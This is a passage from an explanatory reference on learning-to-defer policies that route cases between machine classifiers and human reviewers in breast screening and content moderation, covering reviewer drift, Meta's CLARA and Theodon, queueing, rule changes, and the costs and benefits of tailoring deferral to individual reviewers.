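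The main test used 100,000 news articles in four categories and three simulated reviewers. Each reviewer was always right on two categories and guessed on the others. Their strengths changed during the test. The first reviewer, for example, gradually switched from categories 1 and 2 to categories 3 and 4. The reviewers' availability also changed. The algorithm kept sending articles to reviewers who classified them correctly, and overall accuracy rose during the drift. According to its published schedule, the algorithm made a random choice on about 6% of the articles.

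Random choices do little harm in news sorting, but in a clinic with ten possible diagnoses and one doctor on duty, ten out of eleven would give a patient a random diagnosis. A clinic could explore more safely by sending the doctor a few extra cases, although the paper's proof doesn't cover that version.

To explore, most clinics also need only to defer extra cases. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* notes that if the true outcome always becomes known, the system can score its own answer even on cases it deferred. A biopsy, for instance, shows whether the system would have been right, whoever made the decision, but not what a doctor would have said about an image she never saw.

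### A recovery that nobody sees

The system can detect changes in a reviewer's accuracy only while it defers to her. If it stops deferring after her accuracy falls, it can't detect a later improvement, and her last bad results stay on record.

Bad luck alone can make a system stop deferring to a good reviewer. Suppose the system stops when a reviewer gets two of her last five checked cases wrong. Someone who is right 90% of the time will make at least two mistakes in any given five cases about 8% of the time. Over a few weeks this is almost certain to happen, and the system would then never defer to her again.

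When Mou and colleagues tested a five-image dip in reviewer accuracy, their policies returned to their usual gains straight afterwards. The policies didn't have to detect the recovery, though, because the reviewers went back to a curve the policies had already learned. When the recovery doesn't follow a learned pattern, Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring just to collect feedback.

Always sending a small share of cases to a radiologist can reveal slow changes in her accuracy, such as recovery after a long illness, but not fast ones, such as an improvement after lunch. If the system sends her 5% of cases while she is ten percentage points less accurate than the machine, this adds five mistakes per thousand cases. Once her accuracy has recovered to 95%, compared with the machine's 86%, the counting rule requires 24 checked decisions to establish that she is better. At one case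 in twenty, that takes about 480 cases, or roughly five weeks at the NHS minimum workload.

Cases with known answers would let a hospital measure a reviewer's accuracy without putting patients at risk, even when the machine is keeping all the real cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention that airport security already mixes simulated threats into the X-ray images that baggage screeners watch. A hospital could do the same with old mammograms. The test cases would take up the reviewer's time, and they would also tire her if she tires with every case.

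### Accuracy records as a tool for monitoring workers

A system that tracks a reviewer's accuracy through the day creates a record of that person's performance. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and they want the records used only for the deferral decision. They also point out that a system that takes over more cases whenever it rates the reviewer as unreliable reduces human oversight, which is dangerous if the system is the one making mistakes. They think reviewers should remain able to override it.

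The records would also measure performance poorly, because they cover only the cases the system deferred. Suppose a radiologist is right on 95% of easy images and 75% of hard ones. If the system sends her equal numbers of both, her recorded accuracy is 85%. If a better classifier then handles more of the easy images itself, so that four out of five of her cases are hard, her recorded accuracy falls to 79% even though she reads as well as before.

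The experiments suggest that a clinic would lose little by giving up most of this record. When drift followed the learned pattern, the running record of right and wrong answers added at most 0.36 points, and the rest of the gain came from knowing the time of day. If reviewers tend to change in similar ways, as the English screening data suggest, a clinic could learn the daily pattern from their pooled results with names removed. The fatigue-aware system needs only a count of cases handled, which is less sensitive than a list of mistakes, though an employer could misuse the count too.

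The live record helped most with Annotator 454, who seems to have stopped paying attention partway through the session. It helped almost not at all with the other two, who had passed the attention checks. Its main use is to detect people who have disengaged from the work, which is also what would interest an employer most. The evidence so far doesn't justify keeping such a record for ordinary changes over the day. A clinic that keeps one anyway should delete it at the end of each shift and give managers no access to it.

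## Reviewer-specific models in content moderation

By 2020 Facebook was recording individual reviewers' errors on a scale that no clinic could match. Its system, CLARA (Confidence of Labels and Raters), uses these records to estimate how far to trust a reviewer's decision after it is made. This isn't deferral, because a person has already looked at the post. But a tailored deferral policy would need much the same estimates, so CLARA is the closest system to one that a large platform has publicly described.

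Facebook lists three tasks in which reviewers' mistakes matter: enforcing the rules, labelling examples to train classifiers, and measuring prevalence, which is the share of the content people see that breaks the rules. The usual safeguard is to have several people review the same post and go with the majority. This takes a lot of reviewers' time and gives careless and careful reviewers equal weight.

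### How CLARA weighs two reviewers

CLARA estimates the true label of each post, how common each label is, and an error table for each reviewer, which gives the chance of each verdict for each true label. It does this without an answer key. The program starts with a guess at every post's label, then redraws the labels one at a time, giving more weight to verdicts from reviewers who have mostly agreed with the current labels on other posts. After many passes, the labels and error tables are consistent with each other.

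Here is an invented case with two reviewers. Suppose 30% of the posts in a queue break the rules. Ana flags 95% of the violating posts and 10% of the harmless ones, while Ben flags 70% of the violating posts and 20% of the harmless ones. If Ana flags a post and Ben clears it, the chance that it breaks the rules is

(0.3 · 0.95 · 0.30) / (0.3 · 0.95 · 0.30 + 0.7 · 0.10 · 0.80) = 0.60

The numerator is the chance that a post is violating and gets these two verdicts. The denominator adds the chance that it is harmless and gets them. If the platform wants to be 90% sure before it stops asking, the possible outcomes look like this:

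| Verdicts so far | Chance that the post breaks the rules | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Ana clears | 2% | Leave it up |
| Ana flags | 80% | Ask for another review |
| Ben clears | 14% | Ask for another review |
| Ana flags, Ben clears | 60% | Ask for another review |
| Ana clears, Ben flags | 8% | Leave it up |
| Both flag | 93% | Remove it |

A majority vote would treat both split decisions as ties, but with the error tables, only one of them needs a third reviewer. If Ana reviews this queue first, the roughly 65% of posts she clears don't need a second review.

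In one production deployment, Facebook found that CLARA saved up to 20% of all reviews compared with majority vote. Modelling reviewers individually may account for only part of that saving. A system that used the same average error table for Ana and Ben would estimate an 8% chance of a violation after either of them cleared a post, so it would also stop requesting reviews at that point. It would save more reviews than a system with individual tables, but it would give Ben's decisions too much weight. A fairer test of individual tables would compare them with one average table under the same stopping rule.

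The multiplication is also valid only if Ana and Ben make their mistakes independently. Facebook acknowledges that people's mistakes often correlate with the difficulty of the task. If both find sarcasm hard, matching verdicts on a sarcastic post are weaker evidence than the table indicates.

*CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports in its abstract that the system's estimates of violation rates stay accurate when the quality of the reviewers changes. That is useful to a company whose reviewers come and go, but it doesn't mean that a reviewer's old error table still describes that reviewer.

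### From error tables to a deferral policy

Much of the same team later built a successor, Theodon, which *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes as deployed at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Whereas CLARA uses a single error table for each reviewer, Theodon lets a reviewer's accuracy vary with the score a classifier gives the post. It can therefore represent a reviewer who is reliable on posts that look clearly harmless but unreliable on those that look suspicious.

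This gets very close to the optimal deferral rule. Write θ for the share of posts at a given score that break the rules, ψ for the share of those violating posts that a reviewer flags, and φ for the share of harmless posts at that score that she clears. Her chance of being right is then

θ · ψ + (1 − θ) · φ

A machine that picks the more likely answer is right with probability max(θ, 1 − θ). At a score where 20% of posts break the rules, the machine leaves them all up and is right 80% of the time. Ana would be right on 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 91% of these posts, and Ben on 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 78%. A tailored policy would therefore defer these posts to Ana but not to Ben.

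Meta's published uses of Theodon are monitoring reviewers' performance, measuring prevalence and correcting the classifier's scores, not tailoring deferral to a reviewer. Nguyen and colleagues leave it to future work to manage labelling quality with Theodon's findings. Theodon learns from reviews of a sample drawn to measure prevalence, and the classifier that picks the sample is separate from the ones that remove posts.

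Tests on public data suggest how much each piece of knowledge about a reviewer helps. Online workers had judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive and which genre songs belonged to. Each model used three judgments per item to predict the true label. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| What the model uses | Film reviews | Songs |
|---|---|---|
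| Share of workers who said yes | 0.917 | 0.709 |
| Each worker's overall accuracy | 0.928 | 0.772 |
| The same, and the classifier's score | 0.960 | 0.851 |
| The same, and how each worker's accuracy varies with the score | 0.965 | 0.862 |

Knowing each worker's overall accuracy and the classifier's score both helped. Knowing where on the classifier's scale each worker goes wrong added about half a point on film reviews and one point on songs, differences of less than one standard deviation. The chest X-ray results were similar. One likely reason for the small gains is a shortage of data, since even the worker with the most labels in the film-review data had almost none in some ranges of the score.

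It isn't publicly known whether Meta still runs CLARA or Theodon. At least one of their tasks, measuring violation rates, no longer requires human labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes doing this with labels from a large language model.

No large platform appears to have disclosed a policy that routes posts according to each reviewer's strengths. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual practice as setting two fixed thresholds on a post's estimated harmfulness. The machine removes posts above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one, and sends the rest to human reviewers. This is a population policy, and a crude one, because it doesn't use even the reviewers' average accuracy on each kind of post.

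### Queues, and posts that nobody reviews

Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers for the second quarter of 2023. That is four million posts a month for each reviewer, so people can see only a tiny fraction of them. The posts they do see have to wait for review, and a harmful post that is still up can keep doing harm in the meantime.

In the Lykouris and Weng model, the platform makes three decisions. It keeps or removes each new post, chooses whether to put it in the review queue, and picks which waiting post a free reviewer should see next. The cost of a mistake grows with the time it stays uncorrected. For each type of post, let r be the expected harm per hour if nobody reviews it and the machine makes the less harmful of its two choices. Let ℓ be the number of hours for which people will go on viewing the post, and Q the number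 of posts of that type already waiting. The platform sends a new post for review when

β · r · ℓ ≥ Q

where β sets how much avoided harm counts against delay. As the queue grows, a post has to matter more to get into it. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how quickly people can review that type.

The quantity r differs from closeness to a threshold. Suppose one type of post is equally likely to do one unit of harm or one unit of good per hour. The expected loss is 0.5 an hour whether the machine removes the post or leaves it up. Another type does ten units of good per hour with probability 0.7 and ten units of harm with probability 0.3. The machine should leave this type up, but the expected loss is still 3 an hour. The fixed thresholds would send the first type to reviewers because it's borderline, although reviewing the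 second would prevent six times as much expected loss.

In a simulation where the number of reviewers switched between nine and two, this rule performed close to the best achievable result. Policies that did not account for the queue did much worse, and their losses grew in proportion to how long posts stayed in circulation.

The model also shows how a platform can fail to learn which posts are harmful, because the machine learns only from posts that reviewers have judged. Lykouris and Weng simulated two types of post, one harmful half the time and the other 95% of the time. The first type always had the longer queue, so a standard learning algorithm always sent it to the reviewers. They never saw the second type, and the machine never learned that nearly all of it was harmful. The remedy is a priority queue, never holding more than one post, for types whose harmfulness is still too uncertain.

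All reviewers in this model are perfect and form a single pool. Lykouris and Weng name reviewers of differing skill as an open question. Still, the model suggests that a real platform could tailor to a reviewer's strengths only when she is free and the system is choosing her next post. Before then, as in breast screening, nobody knows who will open a given post.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem for a language model that can pass questions to experts. Under its rule, the model defers when the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the penalty for using an expert plus the penalty for the added delay to other cases. In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for using an expert, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The experts finish a case in 35% of rounds.

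With those costs and no further questions to come, the formulas imply that the system should defer to an idle expert if the model's answer has less than a 69% chance of being right. Each case already waiting lowers that threshold by 8.6 percentage points. The experts in this study are always right. If they could make mistakes, one extra case in the queue would affect the decision as much as an 8.6-point drop in the expert's accuracy. The exact number depends on the chosen costs, but it suggests that a busy platform could lose more by ignoring the length of its queue than by ignoring who is on duty.

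The experiments used mathematics and medical exam questions, not moderation decisions. The medical results are a warning for any platform that relies on a language model's confidence. The system measured confidence by asking the model the same question 20 times and counting how often the answers agreed. When all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that treated agreement as a reliable measure of accuracy had 20 to 65 times the avoidable losses of the best learning policy. The successful algorithms initially treated the model as unreliable, so they consulted the experts and collected the labels they needed. An algorithm that relied on its early averages could accept bad answers indefinitely.

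### Spam and urgent threats

Waiting for the right reviewer takes time, and some posts can't wait. Suppose a harmful post does steady harm for L hours unless somebody removes it. A reviewer who is free now would miss it with probability e₁, and a better one, who is busy, would miss it with probability e₂. Waiting for the better reviewer reduces the expected harm only if the wait is shorter than

L · (e₁ − e₂) / (1 − e₂)

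If the two reviewers miss 15% and 5% of such posts, the platform could wait up to about a tenth of L for the better one. That is about five hours for spam that would circulate for two days, and about 19 minutes for a threat by someone who may act at any moment in the next three hours.

Some mistakes are also easier to remedy than others. A platform can restore a shop's advert that a reviewer mistook for spam, and most people scroll past real spam. If a reviewer dismisses a genuine threat, somebody may get hurt, and no appeal will undo that. Even removing the post may not be enough, because the person who wrote it is still a danger.

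Team accuracy doesn't show this difference. In a queue of 990 possible spam posts and 10 possible threats, a tailored policy might get five more spam decisions right but miss one more threat, for a net gain of four correct decisions. If missing a threat is as bad as 100 mistakes about spam, though, the result is equivalent to 95 more spam mistakes. A platform that wants to tailor should therefore start with content that is common and not urgent, where it has plenty of labels and experiments are less risky. Possible threats should go to the first competent person available, with a specialist checking afterwards.

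### Disagreement that isn't error

Using an error table means assuming that each post has one correct label. That is mostly reasonable for spam, but two careful reviewers may disagree about insults, political satire or reclaimed slurs without either having made a mistake. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists subjectivity, hard cases and unclear guidelines among the causes of disagreement, and models the differing perspectives directly instead of merging them into one answer. Facebook's account of CLARA also includes ambiguous guidelines among the sources of noise, along with mistakes caused by fatigue or pressure.

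A system that infers the correct labels from agreement among reviewers can't distinguish a lack of skill from a different reading of the rules. Suppose ten equally skilled reviewers each label every post, and the system treats the majority label as correct. Four fifths of the posts are clear, and each reviewer gets 95% of those right. The rest depend on an ambiguous sentence in the rules, which six reviewers read narrowly and four read broadly. The six then appear to be right on 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 100% = 96% of posts, and the other four on 0.8 × 95% = 76%.

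That 20-point gap is large enough to change a deferral policy, but it has nothing to do with competence. If two of the six leave and their replacements read the sentence broadly, most reviewers would then read it that way, and the four who had looked worst would look best without having changed how they work.

The same thing can happen to a reviewer who knows more than her colleagues. If she is the only one who understands a piece of slang, the others will outvote her, and her error table will count her correct labels on posts that use it as mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag avoided this difficulty in their hate speech experiment by giving every tweet a known label in advance.

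Platforms can distinguish a reviewer's interpretation of a rule from a mistake. A reviewer who sees the same post again a few weeks later tends to repeat an interpretation but not a mistake. Reviewers can also record which rule they applied, which shows whether those who disagree saw the same facts but read the rule differently. Whoever wrote the rule can also settle ambiguous cases, after which a decision that contradicts the settled answer is an error under that company's rules.

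Until someone settles how disputed posts should be judged, tailoring the deferral policy on them amounts to choosing the outcome by choosing the reviewer. A policy that favours the reviewers with the lowest measured error rates would send these posts to people who share the majority's reading. Measured accuracy would rise, but the minority's reading would disappear from the decisions and from the data used to train the next classifier. Clearer guidelines would reduce the disagreement among all reviewers.

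### When the rules change

Companies also rewrite their rules. In May 2025, the American public radio station WYSU (2025) carried a report that changes at Meta reflected a new emphasis on less restrained speech. Because a company can change its rules suddenly, a moderator's old test results can lose relevance in a way that a doctor's do not, since what counts as a tumour stays the same from year to year.

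Suppose a platform used to forbid a certain kind of insult and now allows it. Under the old rule, a strict reviewer removed 95% of these insults and a lax one removed 70%, so the strict reviewer had the better record. If the platform scores the same decisions by the new rule, the strict reviewer is right on 5% and the lax one on 30%. Neither score predicts what the reviewers will do next. The strict reviewer removed those posts because the old rule required it, and she may learn the new rule faster than the lax one.

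Unlike one person's drift, this makes every reviewer's record on that kind of content misleading on the same day. A population policy also becomes outdated, as does the classifier if its training labels follow the old rule, but updating the population policy takes far fewer checked decisions than updating tailored ones. By the earlier rule for counting labels, telling 75% accuracy from a machine's 86% takes about 62 checked decisions. For a population policy, those 62 can come from randomly chosen reviewers across the company. Refitting a tailored policy for each of 15,000 reviewers would take 930,000 checked decisions for a single kind of content.

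After a rule change, a reviewer's records on unaffected content remain useful if the platform stored which version of which rule applied to each decision. A platform that keeps only one error table per reviewer can't separate the affected decisions from the others and has to start again.

### A workforce that platforms are replacing

Many moderators don't work for the platform whose rules they apply. Meta has long paid people from companies such as Accenture to review posts, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Harrison Dupré recounts in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) that Meta has also outsourced the work to teams in Kenya. A contractor can move people between clients or lose the contract, and the platform then loses the reviewers it has records on.

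Short stays make those records hard to build. Suppose a moderator decides 200 posts a day and the platform checks 5% of them, which yields ten labels a day. If the labels cover ten kinds of content evenly, collecting 62 on each takes 62 working days, or about three months. A moderator who leaves after six months has spent half of her time there without a fitted policy. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) warn in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* that models which predict each person's labels separately are unreliable for people who have labelled little.

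In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take on more of its content enforcement over the next few years. The company also said it would rely less on outside contractors and strengthen its internal workforce, in a passage that RTÉ quoted. Language models have already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and the company plans to raise the share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times.

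*Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Meta employee who told the Guardian that moderation now runs on "skeleton teams", some of which have lost half or two-thirds of their members. A team that loses half its people also loses half its tailored policies, and the remaining reviewers may get a different mix of posts from the one their records cover.

Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more real violations. Taken at face value, the first figure means the machine is only slightly better than the average reviewer: if reviewers are wrong on 10% of posts, the machine is wrong on 8.7%. By the gain formula, that is close to the point where tailoring helps most. If half of the reviewers are right on 94% of posts and the other half on 86%, a policy that defers only to the better half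 is right on 92.7% of posts, against 91.3% for the machine alone. Leaving everything to the machine gives up that 1.4-point gain but saves the cost of the reviewers.

The average probably hides larger differences between kinds of content. Employees told the Guardian that the new systems have trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. A moderator who knows the language well is most likely to outperform the machine on these posts. If Meta cuts reviewers based on the machine's average performance, it may lose the people still worth deferring to.

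Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. The models can therefore learn misreadings that reviewers shared and rules that have since changed. As the models take over more of the work, there will be fewer new human decisions to reveal these errors, unless Meta keeps sending reviewers a random sample of the posts that the models could decide alone.

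## Calculating whether tailoring pays

A clinic and a content platform can use the same calculation to decide whether to tailor a deferral policy. None of the studies described above makes it, so the formula and examples here are this reference's own, with some inputs from published work. It needs five quantities, with the population policy as the baseline:

- G is the accuracy gained when the tailored policy fits the reviewer on duty.
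- D is the accuracy lost under mismatch.
- f is the share of cases decided under mismatch.
- N is the number of cases per reviewer.
- L is the cost of an error.

Tailoring pays when

N · L · [(1 − f) · G − f · D] > cost of labels and retraining

The bracket is the average change in accuracy per case, and multiplying it by N gives the number of errors avoided. G and D are shares of all cases, so N must include the cases the machine doesn't defer. If a doctor reads 5,000 cases under a policy that defers half of them, N is 10,000.

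Before the costs on the right-hand side, tailoring breaks even when the bracket is zero, which happens at

f = G / (G + D)

The threshold does not depend on N or L. If mismatch is more common than the threshold, the policy does harm, and that harm grows with the number of cases.

With two equally busy reviewers, the break-even point can't be above one half. If a coin toss decided which of the two tailored policies to use, accuracy would change by (G − D)/2 on average. A coin toss between two policies can't beat the best single policy for the average reviewer, so D must be at least as large as G.

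### A large gain and a small one

The two invented reviewers, who were good at opposite types of case and worked with a machine that was right 86% of the time, had G = 0.045 and D = 0.055, so their break-even point is 45%. If 5% of cases are mismatched, tailoring avoids 0.95 × 0.045 − 0.05 × 0.055 = 0.04 errors per case, or 200 errors when N = 5,000.

If each reviewer supplies 140 labels, the number that Tailor and colleagues used for skin lesions, at $10 each, the labels cost $1,400 per reviewer. They pay for themselves if an error costs more than $7. Every $1,000 spent on retraining raises that threshold by $5.

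In the second example, G = 0.005 and D = 0.02. At 5% mismatch, tailoring avoids about 19 errors in 5,000 cases, so it recovers the cost of the same labels only if each error costs at least about $75. At 20% mismatch, tailoring has no benefit.

Turnover alone would rarely produce that much mismatch in breast screening. If one reader in ten leaves each year and the old policy stays in place for three months after each departure, f is 2.5%. With the same delay, f would be 12.5% in a moderation team that loses half its members in a year.

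The experiments by Strong and colleagues give rough values of G and D for adaptive policies. G is how much the adaptive policy outperforms the population policy with reviewers like those in training, and D is how much it underperforms the population policy with reviewers whose specialities were missing from training. The adaptive policy had no deficit in nine of their twelve settings. The table shows the other three.

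| Images and overlap between reviewers | G | D | Break-even share of unfamiliar reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 75% |
| Skin lesions, 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 33% |
| Retinal scans, 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 50% |

These break-even points are very approximate because the scores are rounded to two decimals, so a D of 0.01 could be almost anything between 0 and 0.02. They also favor tailoring too much when the policy is fitted to one named person. The adaptive policy had a context set from each unfamiliar reviewer, whereas a locum covering for an absent colleague works under a policy based entirely on that colleague.

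### What a label costs

The price of $10 is realistic for chest X-rays. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, pays separately for taking an image and for reading it. *CY2026 MPFS Final Rule Impact Tables 7xxxx series* lists the 2026 rates. The last column below shows how much an error must cost for 140 labels to pay for themselves in the first example.

| Image | Payment for one reading | 140 labels | Error cost needed |
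|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, one view | $8.35 | $1,169 | $5.85 |
| Chest X-ray, two views | $10.02 | $1,403 | $7.01 |
| Screening mammogram | $35.07 | $4,910 | $24.55 |
| CT angiogram of the chest | $83.50 | $11,690 | $58.45 |

These payments cover reading a real patient's images and writing a report. A test case needs only a verdict, so it should cost less. *ProMedical* (2026), a project on medical language models, paid $4 for each case judged by a licensed physician with at least five years of practice. At that price, 140 labels would cost $560.

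A hospital can also count the doctor's time. *S-Chain* (2025), a collection of annotated brain images, reports about five minutes of work per image, but its total of 600 hours for 12,000 images works out to three minutes each. At these rates, 140 labels would take between seven and twelve hours, though naming a diagnosis is probably quicker than annotating an image.

Somebody also has to establish the correct answers. Having five specialists each read 140 two-view chest X-rays, as in the large radiology experiment, would cost about $7,000. A department of ten doctors could share the answer key for about $700 each. This would raise the cost of tailoring to $2,100 per doctor, and the amount an error must cost for tailoring to pay from $7 to $10.50.

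In breast screening, a false alarm leads to at least some further imaging, and Medicare pays $156.98 for a diagnostic mammogram of both breasts. That is more than six times the break-even error cost of $24.55 in the table, so in the first example the labels easily pay for themselves within a year. In the second example, with 5% mismatch, an error would have to cost $262 for the labels to pay for themselves that quickly. The savings on imaging would cover the labels only in the second year, if the reader's accuracy hasn't changed by then.

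### How noisy a small sample is

The formula treats G as known, but a hospital has to estimate it from each reviewer's labels. For a reviewer with true accuracy q, the standard error of her score on n cases is

√(q · (1 − q) / n)

At 85% accuracy, the standard error is 7 percentage points with 25 labels and 3.6 with 100. Halving it takes four times as many labels. In the chest X-ray data that Gao and colleagues used to train their routing system, 159 radiologists had each read only 15 cases from the X-ray alone. The standard error for one of them would be about 9 points, which is larger than most of the differences a tailored policy is meant to use.

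Suppose a reviewer is right on 85% of some type of case and the machine on 80%. With 25 labels, she has a 16% chance of scoring below 80%, which would lead the system to wrongly keep those cases. With 100 labels, the chance is about 7%. These figures are for one type of case. If 140 labels cover seven diagnoses evenly, each diagnosis has 20, and the standard error of her measured accuracy on each is 8 points.

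The 140 labels are enough in the first example, because the earlier counting rule requires 24 labels on the reviewer's strong type and 62 on the weak one. In the second example, the half-point gain could come from a reviewer who is one point better than the machine on half of the cases, and confirming that takes more than 4,500 labels. At $10.02 each, they cost about $45,000, or about $2,400 for each of the 19 errors avoided in 5,000 cases.

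Once the tailored policy exists, the hospital can test it against the population policy on the same cases. In the first example, exactly one of the two policies gets the case right about 9% of the time, assuming that the machine and the reviewer make their mistakes independently. A gain of 4.5 points would then need around 170 test cases to be two standard errors above zero. A gain of half a point would need about 14,000 at the same rate of disagreement.

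Mou and colleagues ran into this limit when they replayed three annotators' real answers. With 200 answers from each annotator, the 95% interval was 1.7 to 6.0 points for the largest gain and 0.5 to 3.3 points for the second largest.

A department can measure the average gain by pooling its reviewers' results. Ten radiologists would each need to read 1,400 test cases to confirm a gain of half a point. That is still a lot of reading for such a small gain, and the result wouldn't show which of the ten benefit.

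### When one error is much worse than another

So far, every error has had the same cost. Suppose that the 200 errors avoided in the first example are the net result of 204 fewer false alarms and four more missed cancers among 5,000 women. If a missed cancer is as bad as w false alarms, the harm avoided, measured in false alarms, is

204 − 4 · w

| One missed cancer is as bad as | Harm avoided, in false alarms |
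|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 200 |
| 2 false alarms | 196 |
| 51 false alarms | 0 |
| 100 false alarms | −196 |

Tailoring still looks excellent if a missed cancer counts as twice as bad as a false alarm, which is the ratio the radiologists in the large experiment seemed to use. Above a ratio of 51 to one, tailoring does harm. If a false alarm costs only the $157 for further imaging, a missed cancer passes that ratio once it costs more than about $8,000. It's hard to believe that a delayed cancer diagnosis costs less than that, although including the biopsies and anxiety that false alarms cause would raise the threshold.

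The remedy is to include the harms when fitting the policy. In its general form, the joint loss in Strong and colleagues' paper has separate cost functions for the machine's errors and the reviewer's, and each can depend on the true answer. An ideal policy fitted to this loss wouldn't miss four cancers to avoid 204 false alarms if that increased total harm.

A real policy still might, because it is estimated from little data on misses. Even 140 randomly chosen mammograms contain only about one cancer. For a rare and dangerous condition, the hospital may do better to use the population policy for everyone, since it can estimate that policy from all its reviewers' cases.

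Severe errors under mismatch also lower the break-even share. Suppose the policy in the first example avoids 45 false alarms per thousand cases when it fits, but adds 53 false alarms and two missed cancers per thousand under mismatch. If all errors count equally, D is 0.055, as before. If each missed cancer counts as 51 false alarms, D rises to 0.155, and the break-even share falls from 45% to 22.5%.

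### Cases per reviewer and length of employment

The formula doesn't include length of employment, which matters only through the number of cases a person covers and the share of them under mismatch. A manager who reserves tailoring for permanent staff could therefore misjudge where it is worthwhile, because people in the same job can have very different numbers of cases. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) gives minimum annual caseloads for readers of screening mammograms ranging from 480 in the United States to 5,000 in Europe. At those minimums, an American reader would need more than ten years to read as many mammograms as a European reader does in one.

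Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, is an even clearer case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that the median radiologist in its sample read 3.6 scans for this condition a month. Radiologists were active in the sample for 2.2 years, so that rate gives about 95 scans, fewer than the 140 in the context set.

With the accuracies from the first example, tailoring would avoid about four errors over those 2.2 years. The labels would cost $11,690 at the Medicare rate for a CT angiogram, or roughly $3,100 per error avoided. A missed embolism can kill, so that might be worth paying, but the hospital could have a second radiologist read all 95 scans for about $7,900, which is less than the test set costs.

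A moderator who handles 200 posts a day covers about 25,000 in six months. With the same G, D and f, tailoring avoids 1,000 errors. Each error is probably much less serious than a missed embolism, but 140 labels at $4 each would cost only 56 cents per error avoided. The moderator who leaves after six months is therefore a better candidate for a tailored policy than the radiologist who stays for two years.

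Length of employment matters when labels arrive slowly. If collecting them takes the moderator's first three months, the number of errors avoided falls to about 500. Testing her on her first day would recover most of that loss. Staying longer would help in principle for the radiologist, but at 3.6 scans a month, it would take more than three years just to read as many scans as the test contains.

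The number of cases is also easy to find out. NHS services already count how many mammograms each reader examines, and *Guidance on reporting breast images from home* calls for regular audits of these numbers for people who read at home too.

### Staff changes show up on the rota

Some mismatch is avoidable. When a different person takes over, the system can switch to the population policy, and the cases she decides then neither gain nor lose anything. Write s for the share of cases with a known change of reviewer and d for the share with undetected drift. The average change in accuracy becomes

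(1 − s − d) · G − d · D

In the second example, a 20% mismatch eliminated the benefit of tailoring. That remains true if the mismatch is all undetected drift, but if it all comes from staff changes and the system falls back each time, tailoring avoids 20 errors in 5,000 cases. With a reliable fallback, turnover cannot make tailoring reduce accuracy, although every newcomer who gets a tailored policy still needs labels.

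Services know about many staff changes well in advance. *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS breast screening programme* covers services whose readers report images for another service. The two services agree on the volume beforehand, and the visiting readers must take part in PERFORMS or an equivalent test. The receiving service could therefore ask for a visitor's test results before her first case and use them to set her deferral policy, instead of using the population policy.

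Colleagues swap shifts, so the rota doesn't always show who is reviewing. A system should identify the reviewer from the login, and should not apply a tailored policy if several people share an account.

Drift leaves no such trace. The NHS compares breast screening readers' test results with real-life data once a year under *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*. If a lasting change can begin at any time, a yearly check finds it after six months on average. If one reader in ten changes this way each year, about 5% of cases are read by someone whose drift has not yet been detected.

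Even that assumes the yearly check detects every change. At 85% accuracy, a reader's score on 60 cases has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 6.5 points. A real drop of ten points is only about 1.5 times that, so a single comparison would often miss it.

D may be smaller when a reviewer's accuracy drifts than when a new reviewer takes over, because the policy is still tailored to the same person. D is zero if, on each type of case, her accuracy stays above or stays below the machine's. A hospital can therefore start by retesting her on the types where her accuracy is close to the machine's.

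### Starting from the population and moving towards the individual

A hospital doesn't have to choose between the two policies on a reviewer's first day. It can estimate her accuracy on each type of case as

(k · average + n · her score) / (k + n)

where n is the number of her labelled cases of that type. This is the earlier Beta estimate, with k imagined cases at the average accuracy. A suitable value for k is q · (1 − q) divided by the variance of true accuracy among reviewers. With an average of 85%, k is about 51 if reviewers' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, and about 13 if it is 10 points. The table shows how much weight her own score gets.

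| Her labelled cases of this type | Reviewers differ by 5 points | Reviewers differ by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 33% | 66% |
| 100 | 66% | 89% |
| 400 | 89% | 97% |

Suppose the machine is right on 86% of one type of case and the average reviewer on 85%, so the population policy leaves these cases to the machine. With k = 51, a new reviewer who gets 22 of 25 right has an estimated accuracy just below 86%, and the machine keeps deciding. If she gets 23 right, her estimate is 87.3%, and the system starts to defer to her. An average reviewer would get at least 23 right by luck about a quarter of the time, but deferring to her would lower accuracy on that type of case by only one percentage point.

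The compromise adjusts slowly to unusual people. If a newcomer's true accuracy is 75%, the average still raises her estimate by 2.5 points after about 150 labels. Strong and colleagues derive a general bound on the number of labels needed to overcome a wrong starting value. The part of the bound due to the starting value grows in proportion to that value's weight.

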